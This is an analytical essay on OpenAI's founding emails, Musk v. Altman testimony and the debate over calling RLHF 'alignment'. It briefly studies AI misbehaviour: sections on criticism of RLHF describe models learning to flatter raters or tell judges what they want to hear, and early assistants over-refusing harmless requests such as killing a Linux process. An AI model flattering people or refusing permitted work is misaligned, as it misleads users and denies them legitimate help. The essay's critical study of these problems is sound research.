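If she is right, the behaviour of OpenAI's rivals is poor evidence for the first premise, because they were partly reacting to OpenAI. But her conclusion may be too strong, since Google had invented the transformer and had more computers than anyone, and would probably have built something like GPT-3 eventually. The disagreement is about how long that would have taken. Hurrying did little harm if Google was one year behind, but if Google was five years behind, OpenAI gave up several years in which everyone could have worked on safety with less pressure.

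OpenAI's own schedule bears on the second premise. About eleven months passed between the Microsoft deal and the first paid access to GPT-3 in June 2020. In that time the companies had to build the computer and OpenAI had to train and test the model, which left little time for holding it back. OpenAI kept the model on its own machines, so rivals couldn't copy it directly. But they could read about its size and results in the GPT-3 paper, and the scaling-laws paper had already shown them what to expect from larger models. According to Hao, researchers at Google, DeepMind, Meta and several Chinese companies took more interest in large models after GPT-3, though most of their employers held back until ChatGPT. OpenAI therefore got a lead of about two years over most of its competitors, but during that time it was also showing them what to build.

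Evidence on the third premise is mixed. Amodei, who had made the argument, left soon after GPT-3 and co-founded Anthropic, so he was no longer at OpenAI to make sure it used the time well. OpenAI did hold back its next major model for longer. *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams* (Heath, 2026), an article on the unsealed court evidence, quotes an unpublished book that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, was co-writing. The book describes Altman demonstrating GPT-4 at Gates's house on 24 August 2022, more than six months before OpenAI released the model in March 2023.

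Several former colleagues of Altman have described him as careless about safety reviews. Tasha McCauley, who was on the board that dismissed him for a few days in November 2023, confirmed some of the board's reasons in a deposition quoted by Heath. Altman had told the directors that an internal safety board had approved three enhancements to GPT-4, a claim they came to regard as a misrepresentation. He had also failed to tell them about ChatGPT before its release and about a test of GPT-4 in India that went ahead without a review. Mira Murati, formerly OpenAI's chief technology officer, testified that Altman had wrongly told her the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the safety board (Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting Stuff*).

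McCauley had voted to dismiss Altman, so she had her own decision to defend. The events also took place three or four years after Amodei made his argument. They suggest that he was too optimistic if he expected OpenAI to stay cautious under commercial pressure, but they are not evidence of whether he believed the argument in 2019.

### Language, computers and safety in the founders' emails

Musk first sued in February 2024. In the case that went to trial in Oakland, California, in April 2026, he accused Altman, Brockman and OpenAI of abandoning the non-profit mission he had funded and of enriching themselves. Many of the founders' emails appear in two collections. OpenAI published one, *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit* (2024), in its own defence. The other, The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026), summarises the trial exhibits.

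The founders' emails to Musk are useful evidence because they weren't written for reviewers or the public. But Musk was paying for much of the work and was known to fear AI, so anything the founders told him about safety may also have been meant to keep his support.

Safety was part of the plan from the start. In June 2015 Altman proposed a laboratory that would create the first general AI, and wrote that "safety should be a first-class requirement". That October he suggested a safety board whose approval would also be needed to release anything dangerous. In January 2016 Sutskever emailed Musk that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI, and that sharing everything was the right policy until then because it helped with recruitment. His email weakens the charge that OpenAI invented the dangers of openness to publicise GPT-2, because he wrote it three years before that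 model's release. It also shows that the founders valued openness partly as a way to hire people, although OpenAI had presented it to the public as a principle.

The emails also show how late language became important.

| Date | Writer | Language | Computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2016 | Sutskever | AI was "doing pretty badly" at it | Large clusters helped, but good ideas mattered more |
| June 2017 | Sutskever | Simulated agents were learning to invent one of their own | OpenAI needed ten times as many graphics chips within two months |
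| July 2017 | Sutskever | Convincing chatbots should exist within three years | OpenAI should go from 600 graphics chips to 5,000 as soon as possible |
| January 2018 | Brockman | Not part of the plan for software | OpenAI should build its own chips and a massive data centre |
| December 2018 | Altman | OpenAI was making "fast progress" | OpenAI was negotiating a move from Google's computers to Microsoft's |

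For most of this period the founders expected to reach AGI through self-play, in which a program competes against copies of itself, so its opponents get harder as it improves. Dota 2 was their main example. OpenAI's program beat a top player in August 2017, and Sutskever testified that the win started the discussion about forming a for-profit company. "The realization is that to make progress in AI, you need a big computer," he told the jury, according to an Associated Press report carried by WTOP.

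OpenAI's leaders therefore decided about ten months before GPT-1 existed that they needed far more money and computing power, so GPT can't have been the reason. They are also unlikely to have wanted the money and computing power to apply human feedback to language, because the results they had published with the method covered only simulated robots and Atari games. OpenAI was already looking for a way to pay for larger experiments of some kind when GPT-2 started to look promising.

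On 12 June 2017, the day before OpenAI announced its result on learning from human preferences, Sutskever emailed Musk the first of a series of progress updates. He covered computing, Dota, new games, robotics and self-play, and referred to a few smaller projects without naming them, but he did not mention human feedback. He may have left it out because he thought Musk would find the other work more exciting. Still, if OpenAI's leaders had seen the method as central to making AGI safe, a report to a donor who feared AI would have been a natural place to mention it.

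A month later Sutskever listed what OpenAI needed "to be in the business of building safe AGI": the best results in the field every year, more chips, more staff and an overwhelming advantage in hardware, none of which is safety work. He seems to have thought that safety depended on who built AGI first, because he added that with enough money OpenAI had a real chance of setting the conditions under which AGI would be created. The Charter made much the same case in public the following April. Because OpenAI's leaders were already using this argument privately, it is less likely that they invented it for the public, although they were also using it to ask for money.

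Brockman wrote more about safety in January 2018, when Musk was threatening to distance himself from OpenAI. He called the moral high ground "our biggest tool". He wrote that to keep it, OpenAI had to try to remain a non-profit and put increasing effort into the problem of controlling AI, rather than the token effort, or "fig leaf", Musk had noticed at other institutions. "It doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies," he added. He believed that OpenAI was on course to solve safety, at least in broad terms, within three years.

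This email is good evidence that safety was useful to OpenAI's reputation, since Brockman said so himself. But it is also evidence that he took the danger seriously, because he wanted the safety work to be real so that people wouldn't die.

In December 2018, two months before OpenAI announced GPT-2, Altman sent Musk another update. After describing progress on Dota and the robotic hand, he said he hoped OpenAI could produce short stories and "a good dialogue bot" the following year. The published part of the email gives no safety reason for the language work and doesn't mention human feedback. From this email alone, a reader would conclude that GPT-2 was one of several impressive demonstrations. But Amodei may have wanted the model for a different purpose that Altman didn't think worth mentioning.

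The record also includes financial motives. While negotiating with Musk in September 2017, Sutskever and Brockman admitted that they had let the prospect of a financial return in two or three years influence their decisions. Brockman had asked in his diary what would take him to a billion dollars. In his deposition, which Heath quotes, he said that the mission was his primary motivation and that money "definitely mattered" as a secondary one. The 2017 admission and the diary entry are about how to structure the company, not about the choice between language models and games.

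### What OpenAI asked Microsoft for

Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, testified about the 2019 investment that OpenAI had told Microsoft it needed more data and computing power, which would make its systems far more powerful. He said OpenAI wanted giant data centres full of expensive computers, and that most people at Microsoft were very sceptical of its claims. WTOP also reports that Microsoft was looking for a way to compete with Google.

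Scott had been one of the sceptics. Big Technology's *Satya, Sam To Take The Stand This Week* quotes an email in which he doubted that an AGI breakthrough was near and complained that OpenAI was treating Microsoft "like a bucket of undifferentiated GPUs", meaning interchangeable graphics chips. It also reports that Microsoft worried about losing OpenAI to Amazon. Scott described OpenAI's request as being about capabilities, but a pitch to a software company would be expected to focus on those, and OpenAI may have had other reasons for wanting the computers.

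To limit what investors could demand, OpenAI advised them in its 2018 terms to regard the money "in the spirit of a donation". But according to a filing by Musk's lawyers that Heath excerpts, Microsoft's board approved $2 billion and then put in $1 billion, hoping that the smaller sum would "press OpenAI to commercialize". The filing also quotes Microsoft's chief financial officer calling the deal "a good investment". The lawyers wrote that Microsoft later told Altman that OpenAI had to earn $100 million in revenue to secure the next $10 billion. They chose these details to help Musk's case, but the quoted phrases seem to come from Microsoft's own documents.

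In October 2020, Altman defended the decision to license GPT-3 to Microsoft by telling Musk that OpenAI couldn't compete with DeepMind "without many billions of dollars", and that Microsoft seemed the way to get them with the least compromise. This shows a weakness in the lead-time argument that Amodei's premises leave out. OpenAI funded its lead with money from an investor that wanted products, and releasing them used up the time the lead was meant to provide.

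### What the court did not decide

This case will not produce a ruling on why OpenAI built its models. The judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, told the lawyers that it was "not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence", as AP reported. Musk's lawyer said that AI could kill everyone, but she refused to let him tell the jury that, according to Delouya, Gold and Maruf (2026) in *Elon Musk’s courtroom showdown with Sam Altman started this week*. She noted that Musk had founded an AI company.

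The court allowed some testimony about danger. Stuart Russell, whose worries about intelligent machines were cited in the 2017 paper on human feedback, testified as a paid expert for Musk. He said the first company to develop AGI would have a large and growing advantage, and that the race to be first was itself a threat to humanity. Amodei's argument for speed also depends on a lead being valuable. But if every developer believes this, they all have a reason to hurry, and none of them gets much time to spare.

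International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026) reports that on 18 May 2026, the jury deliberated for less than two hours before finding that Musk had sued too late, and the judge adopted its advisory verdict. Depending on the claim, he was too late to sue over harms from before August 2021, November 2021 or August 2022. Musk said he would appeal. Neither the jury nor the judge decided whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission or whether it had trained GPT-3 for safety or for profit.

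The lawyers also shaped the evidence. KIOS's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026) describes how OpenAI's side used private messages to portray Musk as hungry for power, while Musk's side used others to portray Altman and Brockman as hungry for money. A memo on why language models suited human feedback would have helped neither side. The emails OpenAI published also have passages blacked out, including one directly after Altman's remark about language. Musk left the board in February 2018, four months before GPT-1, so the most detailed correspondence ends before the decisions that matter most to this dispute. His departure probably makes money and control look more important than they were in the laboratory, and research plans less important.

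Hao's account covers the missing period, but she is also selective about what she includes. The climate news outlet Drilled describes her book as arguing that AI is a colonial project and that Altman and his allies are seeking imperial power. That view gives her reason to emphasise ambition and to doubt that OpenAI's rivals would have built the same thing. But she describes Amodei as wanting a language model for alignment research, which makes her more believable on this point, because her thesis would be simpler if he had used safety as a pretext.

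Hao's account of the leaders' other reasons fits the emails fairly well. Sutskever had been asking for larger experiments since 2017, and Brockman had listed public demonstrations among the things OpenAI's software team should produce. According to the Nadella draft, Gates wanted a capable AI assistant and doubted OpenAI's approach. The most important claim for the safety interpretation, that Amodei argued for speed to gain time, has less support. It rests mainly on Hao's reporting, and her book came out about five years after GPT-3.

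## How RLHF became a product method and was called alignment

The emails and testimony from Musk's lawsuit contain little about human feedback, but OpenAI wrote about it at length starting in January 2022. That month, it made InstructGPT the default for its API customers. InstructGPT was a set of GPT-3 versions trained to follow instructions. In its announcement, OpenAI called this the first time it had applied its alignment research to its product.

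### How OpenAI trained InstructGPT

GPT-3 continues text, so customers had to write prompts that an answer would naturally follow. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* called GPT-3's training objective "misaligned" because predicting the next word on a web page is a different goal from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely. Any customer could have noticed this kind of misalignment. When researchers asked GPT-3 in French for a short story about a frog that travels back to ancient Greece, it produced more writing assignments, while InstructGPT wrote the story.

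The researchers trained InstructGPT in three steps:

1. Contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on them. This step used about 13,000 prompts.
2. Contractors ranked between four and nine answers to the same prompt. One ranking of nine answers gives 36 comparisons between pairs. The researchers used rankings for about 33,000 prompts to train a reward model with six billion parameters.
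3. The researchers trained the model from the first step to score well on the reward model, using about 31,000 prompts from customers and a penalty for drifting, as in the earlier work on summaries.

The contractors also wrote the first prompts, because GPT-3's customers rarely gave it plain instructions. Later prompts came from customers who tried early versions of InstructGPT on OpenAI's website. Customers asked the model to write something in nearly half of their prompts, and only 8% of the prompts were chat.

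OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through the freelance marketplace Upwork and the data-labelling company Scale AI. It chose people who did well on a screening test of how reliably they spotted toxic, sexual or political text, whether they ranked answers as the researchers did, and how they replied to delicate requests. Of the 19 who answered a survey, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American, and about three quarters were under 35. The contractors agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons.

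When the contractors were producing training data, OpenAI told them to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness. For the final evaluations it reversed the order, because truthfulness and harmlessness were "what we really care about". The researchers explained that a model which puts harmlessness first has to refuse some requests, and that deciding which ones is hard. A customer might want toxic text, for example, to train a filter that detects it. The reason is sensible, but the choice meant that the first product OpenAI described as aligned would usually help with a harmful request, which the researchers said was perhaps its greatest limitation.

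### What the training improved

People preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those from GPT-3, which had 175 billion. The largest InstructGPT model, which was the same size as GPT-3, did better still.

| Measure | InstructGPT compared with GPT-3 |
|---|---|
| Human preference, both with 175 billion parameters | Preferred 85% of the time, or 71% when GPT-3's prompt included examples of following instructions |
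| Inventing facts in tasks such as summarising | 21% of the time, against 41% |
| Truthful and informative answers to questions that invite common errors | About twice as often |
| Toxic text when the prompt asks for respect | About 25% less |
| Toxic text with no such request | About the same |
| Toxic text when the prompt asks for it | Much more |
| Bias about gender and other social groups | No significant improvement |

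The gains in truthfulness are safety gains, at least in the everyday sense. The toxicity results mostly reflect obedience, since the model was more polite than GPT-3 when asked to be polite and nastier when asked to be nasty. Reinforcement learning may not have helped with toxicity at all. Human raters found the least toxic text came from a model that OpenAI had trained only on the contractors' examples. But they also liked that model's text least, and the researchers suspected that many of its answers were very short or broken.

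Raters' preferences also affected how the models answered. The models often hedged on questions with plain answers, and the researchers suspected this was partly because they had told contractors to reward humility. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, InstructGPT offered several theories instead of rejecting the premise. These mistakes are harmless, but this kind of training produces whatever raters reward, including the appearance of careful thought.

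RLHF at first made the model worse at some other tasks, including reading comprehension and translation from French. Researchers call such a loss an "alignment tax". OpenAI reduced it by mixing some of GPT-3's original training text into the reinforcement learning. The model then beat GPT-3 on one test of common sense but still did worse on translation and two reading tests.

The researchers argued that a low alignment tax was good for safety, because developers would be tempted to use unaligned models if aligned ones were less capable. Christiano had worried about the cost of human feedback for a similar reason. But a company that cared only about sales would also want a method that pleased customers without making the model much less capable, so we can't tell from the low tax which motive was stronger.

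The reinforcement learning for the largest model took less than 2% of the computing power OpenAI had used to train GPT-3. The researchers concluded that, for their customers' tasks, spending more on alignment was a better investment than training larger models. This supported shifting effort from scaling to alignment, but it was also advice on how to improve a product cheaply.

### How OpenAI used the word in 2022

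OpenAI announced that it had used RLHF to make its models "safer, more helpful, and more aligned". The same announcement suggested that the training "unlocks" abilities GPT-3 already had but that were hard to bring out with prompts. OpenAI therefore openly described RLHF both as alignment and as a way to get more out of a model, which is evidence against the claim that it hid the technique's commercial usefulness behind talk of safety.

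The InstructGPT paper defines alignment as acting in accordance with the user's intentions, including implicit ones such as not wanting to hear falsehoods. The researchers took this aim from the 2018 paper by Leike and others that proposed recursive reward modelling. They admitted that the term "the user" hides some difficult choices about whose intentions to follow. The contractors had to guess what the people who wrote the prompts wanted. The researchers wrote the contractors' instructions, and paying customers supplied most of the tasks. A customer might want a model that keeps people on its website as long as possible, which those people may not want.

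Following a user's intentions is alignment in the everyday sense, and has no obvious connection with preventing a catastrophe. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* acknowledges that it doesn't directly address the problems that arise only with superhuman systems. It justifies the work on the grounds that practising on real models shows which techniques work, and that RLHF is a component of debate, amplification and recursive reward modelling.

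Leike, Schulman and Jeffrey Wu set out the connection more fully in OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research*, published on 24 August 2022. They began by warning that unaligned AGI could pose substantial risks to humanity. Under their plan, OpenAI would train AI systems with human feedback, then train systems to help people judge AI, and finally train systems to do alignment research. They expected people to find checking this research much easier than producing it, especially with help from AI.

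RLHF was only the first part, and they didn't expect it to be enough. They warned that a model might learn to tell its judges "what they want to hear". They also wrote that aligning the API was much easier than aligning AGI, because people could supervise most of the tasks and the models weren't smarter than their users.

OpenAI had also started on the second part by training a model to criticise summaries. People who read the criticisms found 50% more flaws on average. This is better evidence of a safety purpose than anything in the January announcement, because a company that only wanted a popular product could have stopped at the first part. But the plan as a whole was speculative, and OpenAI conceded that the least capable model able to help with alignment research might already be too dangerous to use.

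The two texts had different readers. The January announcement was about a product. It described the models as far from fully aligned and listed their faults, but didn't mention AGI. The August statement was partly an appeal for researchers to join the company. Someone who read only the January announcement could reasonably conclude that alignment was a quality of good software that OpenAI had partly achieved. In the August statement, the word also referred to an unsolved problem that all of humanity might need to work on together.

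The InstructGPT researchers came close to admitting that the "alignment" label depends on motive. In a footnote, they observed that companies often fine-tune models on human data to perform well on the companies' own tasks, and said their work differed because it aimed to advance the alignment of general-purpose models. Other researchers were already training language models to follow instructions, using collections of academic tasks, and treated this as research on how well a model handles unfamiliar tasks. OpenAI's human data worked better for its customers. When its researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on two of the academic collections, people preferred InstructGPT's answers to those of the resulting models nearly 80% of the time. But if such training counts as alignment because of its aim, nobody can confirm the label by examining the finished model.

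### Helpful, honest and harmless

OpenAI's team had borrowed some of its vocabulary from Anthropic. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), Askell, Bai and colleagues defined an AI system as aligned if it is helpful, honest and harmless. They chose these words because they were "simple and memorable" and seemed to cover most of what people want. They admitted that the criteria are partly subjective and can conflict, and said that whoever deploys a system must take responsibility for how they define alignment.

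By this definition, a chatbot that refuses to help build a bomb, and that says so when it doesn't know something, is fairly well aligned. Askell and her co-authors also warned that future systems could produce "truly devastating results", and they agreed that aligning extremely capable AI would be a different kind of problem. They argued that the best way to approach it was to align current models first. Success would give researchers a baseline for studying harder cases, while repeated failure would be a persuasive argument for more alignment research and more caution about building larger models.

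The second half of this argument makes the project more than a product plan, because few companies say in advance how their own failure should slow them down. The weakness of the first half is that success with a chatbot may reassure people about systems for which it is poor evidence.

Anthropic's first experiment showed that part of the definition was easy to satisfy. The researchers began each conversation with about 4,600 words of text containing 14 made-up exchanges with a well-behaved assistant. This alone improved the models' scores on tests of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, and barely reduced the large models' abilities. None of the examples showed the assistant refusing a dangerous request, yet the models often avoided harmful behaviour. But Askell and colleagues noted that a model that imitates an honest expert may only look honest, and may imply that it can book a flight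 when it can't. They expected training on human preferences to go further than imitation.

### Can helpfulness and harmlessness be separated?

Anthropic trained such an assistant the following year. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes two sets of comparisons. For the first, workers asked the model for help with any task and chose the more helpful and honest of two answers. For the second, workers tried to provoke the model into bad behaviour, such as planning a bank robbery, and chose the more harmful answer. For this second set, training treated the answer the worker had not chosen as the better one.

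| Models the workers talked to | Helpfulness comparisons | Harmlessness comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| An early model that imitated the well-behaved assistant | 44,000 | 42,000 |
| The same model, with a reward model picking its best answers | 52,000 | 2,000 |
| Models that Anthropic had trained with RLHF and updated about once a week | 22,000 | None |

The researchers trained reward models on each set separately and tested them on the other. The models' accuracy was well below the 50% expected from guessing. A reward model trained only on helpfulness tends to favour a detailed robbery plan over a refusal, because the user asked for one. A model trained only on harmlessness tends to make the opposite mistake and favour evasive answers to ordinary questions.

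Developers can train a model to be helpful without also training it to be harmless. Anthropic's models trained only to be helpful were far easier to provoke into harmful behaviour than those trained to be both, although the algorithm was the same. RLHF trains a model towards whatever the comparisons reward, so any protection against misuse has to come from the data and the developer's instructions to the workers. The claim that RLHF is safety work is therefore too broad, because it could be true of some training runs but not others.

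Bai and colleagues wrote that OpenAI had not included harmlessness training in InstructGPT. That is slightly too strong, since OpenAI had asked its contractors to take harmful content into account, but it fits OpenAI's instruction to put helpfulness first. InstructGPT was closer to the helpful-only models in Anthropic's experiment.

The separation isn't complete, though. Anthropic told the workers who judged helpfulness that lying isn't helpful, so this data also provided some training in honesty. That training was fairly weak, because workers rarely checked facts and often preferred answers with broken web links. Anthropic also let workers decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmful" meant, and its researchers agreed with them on only about 63% of sampled comparisons.

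A model also needs skill to be harmless in a useful way. Early in the project, many of Anthropic's models recommended therapy to anyone who expressed even slight displeasure. Refusing was easy to learn, and the workers had picked out only the worst answers, so the data didn't show what a good reply to a harmful request looked like. The researchers wanted something more like a "hostage negotiator", which would explain why a request was harmful and perhaps talk the person out of it. They partly fixed the problem by using a larger share of helpfulness prompts in training. Larger reward models were also better at learning from helpfulness and harmlessness data together, so greater capability was part of the solution for this kind of safety.

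The researchers also reported an "alignment bonus". RLHF made small models worse at standard tests, but it improved models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters when they answered without examples in the prompt, and did no harm when they had examples. It also made models specialised in programming better at it. The researchers concluded that developers had little reason to release a model without such training. This was good news for anyone who worried that safety training would make models less capable. It also means that, by Anthropic's own measurements, its alignment training made large models more capable.

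Neither set of comparisons could show how a model would behave once people were no longer able to correct it.

### ChatGPT and the case for releasing it

OpenAI released ChatGPT three months after its August statement. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) places ChatGPT after InstructGPT in the series of language models trained with RLHF. Schulman wrote the August statement with two others, and Christiano believed that Schulman's team had built ChatGPT. The statement is therefore the best guide to what ChatGPT's makers thought RLHF was for shortly before the release.

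It doesn't mention a chatbot for the public, though, so it isn't a statement of ChatGPT's purpose. Schulman and his co-authors hoped that future versions of InstructGPT and two other models would assist alignment researchers. They also valued the API as a place to test alignment techniques, because customers brought it many kinds of tasks they were "willing to pay money for". Some of those customers had complained that InstructGPT was less creative than the original models, something OpenAI hadn't learned from standard tests. A free chatbot could supply far more feedback of this kind, so this argument for the API would also have supported releasing one.

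OpenAI later made the argument explicitly in *How we think about safety and alignment*, which it wrote after releasing its o1 model in late 2024. It called the release of ChatGPT a "Rorschach test". People who expected AGI to arrive in a sudden jump thought the release was bad for safety, while those who expected gradual progress saw it as a chance to learn. OpenAI said it had taken the first view when it withheld GPT-2 and had since adopted the second, in which "deployment aids rather than opposes safety".

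OpenAI's researchers used this reasoning before ChatGPT, when they defended InstructGPT in March 2022 partly as a way to learn from real customers. It is also a convenient belief for a company with products to sell, because it makes each release count as a contribution to safety. It is convincing only if the company changes its models in response to what it learns and would hold one back if it learned something alarming. OpenAI did write that it might restrict a future model to trusted users or not release it at all, but it left out the race between rivals that its Charter had warned about.

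### The dispute over the label

Academic critics have objected to calling RLHF "alignment". They mostly accept that it improves language models but dispute what developers infer from the improvement.

Lambert and colleagues trace the ideas behind RLHF back to 1662, when the *Port-Royal Logic* argued that a good decision depends on how likely an outcome is as well as how desirable. Later thinkers assumed that people's preferences could be measured, and engineers developed ways to find the best action when success is clearly defined, such as using the least energy. Reinforcement learning grew out of that engineering. A reward function for a machine gives the same number for the same situation every time, and some behaviour scores best. Human preferences change, conflict and depend on context, but developers applied much the same mathematics to them.

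On this view, a reward model is a training target and shouldn't be mistaken for a description of human values. The word "value" adds to the confusion, because in reinforcement learning it means an estimate of future reward, while in ethics it means something like a moral principle. Lambert and his co-authors also complained in 2023 that developers had released few reward models and done little to test them, although a company's choices about good behaviour enter the system through these models.

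Their history partly supports both sides of the dispute over RLHF's origins. They trace its use with language models to work on how alignment might scale, meaning the 2018 paper by Leike and others. But they also introduce RLHF as a technique that makes language models "easier to use and more effective", which could describe any product feature.

In *AI Alignment through Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback?*, Dahlgren Lindström, Methnani and colleagues (2024) criticize RLHF more broadly. They accept that it has improved performance but call it "woefully insufficient" for safe and ethical AI. They argue that helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness conflict. A model that avoids all harm may refuse to explain how to "kill" a Linux process, which only means stopping a program. A model that seems helpful because it talks like a person, for instance by saying "I'm sorry", may mislead people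 about what it is. Raters also tend to prefer answers that agree with them, so training for approval can produce flattery at the expense of truth.

They also ask whose values a model learns. Workers paid to rate answers have reason to guess what their employer wants, and the employer is usually American or at least Western. They argue that no technical method could align a general-purpose system with everyone's values. They recommend smaller models for limited purposes, whose developers can define safe behaviour and check for it.

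The point about flattery is the most damaging, because the problem comes from how RLHF works and more raters wouldn't necessarily fix it. OpenAI had given a similar warning in August 2022. The argument about universal values is weaker against the original papers. The InstructGPT paper says its model was aligned to a particular group of people for a particular use, and that nobody could satisfy everyone at once. Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues have a better case against companies that repeat the word "alignment" without those qualifications.

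Spelda and Stritecky (2025), in *Security practices in AI development*, classify RLHF as "domain adaptation", adjusting a model trained for one kind of task so that it does well at another. In this case, a model that continues web pages becomes one that follows instructions. They argue that RLHF could guarantee safety only if it removed every unsafe ability the model had picked up from its original training text. It can't, because raters make mistakes, the reward model may learn the wrong pattern from their choices, and nobody can list every harmful thing a general-purpose model might do.

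Testing can't guarantee that a model is safe either. A program with 30 successive yes-or-no branches can run in more than a billion ways, too many to check one by one, and a language model accepts far more varied input. Spelda and Stritecky cite experiments in which fewer than 100 additional training examples undid a model's alignment and restored its harmful abilities. This suggests that the training had mostly made those abilities harder to reach, which fits OpenAI's description of RLHF as a way to bring out what a model can already do. Spelda and Stritecky conclude that such methods suit product development but are bad for giving guarantees, and that companies use safety tests and announcements partly to make commercial development acceptable.

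A guarantee is a very high standard, however. Seat belts don't guarantee that a driver will survive, but their inventors were still working on safety. The objection works against a company that promises its model is safe because it used RLHF. It is much weaker against the claim that RLHF makes some harms less common, which OpenAI's and Anthropic's measurements support.

Even critics of RLHF treat it as a standard part of alignment work. Spelda and Stritecky call it the main method for matching language models to human preferences. They also describe newer methods that train on preferences without a reward model, or that reward a system for passing an automatic check. In *How we think about safety and alignment*, OpenAI still reported using RLHF to train a new model, with AI-written criticisms to help people notice flaws, as it had planned in 2022. But it wrote that no single measure was likely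 to be the solution, and it was cautious about assuming that current training would produce alignment by default. By 2025, OpenAI and its critics agreed that RLHF was not enough, but they still disagreed about whether a method that is only one layer of protection can be called alignment.

### What product documents can show about origins

The documents from 2022 show how "alignment" came to describe a commercial product. OpenAI had presented human feedback as safety research since 2017, when the method had no use in office work. It then used the same vocabulary for InstructGPT, the default model in a paid service, and measured success largely by which answers people preferred.

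The label was also looser than the announcement suggests. OpenAI said that InstructGPT models had been available for testing for more than a year and credited RLHF for their improvement. But according to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the early versions that customers tried were trained only by supervised fine-tuning on the contractors' written examples, without a reward model.

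These documents cannot establish why Christiano and his colleagues developed RLHF, because OpenAI wrote them more than four years later, when it had customers to attract. But they are what we would expect if his account is right. The InstructGPT paper credits OpenAI's alignment team, lists Christiano as an author, and cites the work on games, style and summaries as earlier stages of the same research. The documents could have counted against his account if they had shown that a product team developed the method and borrowed the word "alignment" afterwards. However, by 2022 OpenAI had good reason to tell the story in a way that matched his account.

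## Estimates of how far RLHF sped up AI development

How much RLHF sped up AI is a separate question from why people developed RLHF. Nobody can observe how AI would have progressed without RLHF, so estimates of its effect are judgements.

The most detailed figures come from the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, where Christiano argued mainly with Oliver Habryka, who leads the team that runs LessWrong. Both were guessing, and Christiano called some of his numbers wild guesses. But because they gave numbers, we can see which assumptions their disagreement depends on.

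### ChatGPT as $10 billion of investment

Habryka treated the release of ChatGPT as equivalent to about $10 billion of extra spending on AI capabilities. He thought it had started an arms race between Google and Microsoft and raised OpenAI's valuation. He gave RLHF most of the credit, because he considered it the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3. He also pointed out that no other capabilities-focused laboratory had set up its own RLHF system in the year and a half between the two. He excluded Anthropic from this comparison because so many of its staff had come from OpenAI.

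The gap was actually about two and a half years, which helps his argument. But OpenAI had made other substantial changes besides RLHF. Christiano replied that it had significantly improved the underlying model in the meantime, trained ChatGPT to talk directly to ordinary users, and made it much easier to try.

Christiano also thought $10 billion was far too much to credit to one release. The existence of OpenAI, the training of GPT-3, decisions at Google, and Microsoft's willingness to invest all affected spending too. If each got credit on that scale, he argued, the total would be many times larger than the variation to be explained.

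He later found a flaw in this objection. Independent influences partly cancel out, so the squares of their typical sizes add up, but the sizes themselves don't. A hundred influences that each typically move investment by $10 billion would together typically move it by $100 billion, not $1 trillion. Another participant added that counterfactual effects can overlap. If a company needed both of its founders to exist, each can correctly claim the whole company as their effect.

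To defend his figure of $10 billion, Habryka estimated that total investment in AI in 2023 was $200–500 billion, with about $100 billion going to new companies and the rest spent inside firms such as Google and Microsoft. He guessed that the total varies by about 50% depending on the year, and that successful products explain half of that variation. On these guesses, $50–125 billion depends on successful products, and $10 billion is 8–20% of that amount. He thought this share was about right for what he called by far the biggest AI product of the last few years.

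One participant thought the totals were too high. If a technology company spent $50 billion on AI, with two dollars going to equipment for every dollar of salary, and paid an average of $300,000, it would have to employ about 55,000 people on AI, when its entire staff was perhaps 100,000 to 200,000. The participant guessed that the major companies together would spend about $50 billion. Adding Habryka's $100 billion for new companies gives $150 billion, and ChatGPT's $10 billion would then be nearly 7% of the total. So if Habryka overestimated total investment, he underestimated ChatGPT's share, unless the $10 billion was also too high.

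### From dollars to weeks

When Christiano saw how broadly Habryka was counting investment, he said he would probably accept an estimate that it had increased by $10 billion, or 2–5% of the total. They still disagreed about how much RLHF had sped up AI development.

| Assumption or estimate | Christiano | Habryka |
|---|---|---|
| Extra investment due to ChatGPT | 2–5% of the total, on Habryka's broad definition | 2–5% of the total |
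| How much more this money speeds up AGI than other AI spending does | No adjustment given | 3 to 5 times |
| How much later AGI would come if OpenAI had not released ChatGPT | 1–4 weeks | 8–16 weeks |
| RLHF's share of ChatGPT's effect | Small, since supervised training would have worked nearly as well | At least half |

Most of the gap between Christiano's and Habryka's estimates comes from different assumptions about how much the extra spending would speed up progress. If progress were proportional to spending, an extra 2–5% for one year would save 2–5% of a year, or about 1 to 2.6 weeks. Christiano expected diminishing returns and put the effect of a one-year increase at less than a week. Habryka multiplied the percentage by three to five because he thought much of the new money would go directly into building AGI, whereas most AI spending goes into applications. That gives 6–25% of a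 year, or about 3 to 13 weeks, which is most of the way to his estimate of 8–16 weeks. He got the rest from a small chance that ChatGPT had made the race between companies much worse, and from an expectation that new investment would attract more.

The gap depends mainly on what the money paid for, and neither man had data on that. Habryka said he was hugely uncertain about his multiplier.

Their estimates differed even more for RLHF itself. If RLHF was responsible for half of ChatGPT's effect, Habryka's estimate implies that it sped up AGI by 4–8 weeks. Christiano didn't give a percentage, but if RLHF's share was a tenth, his estimate implies less than three days. On these assumptions, they differed by a factor of 4 to 8 on ChatGPT and 20 to 40 on RLHF.

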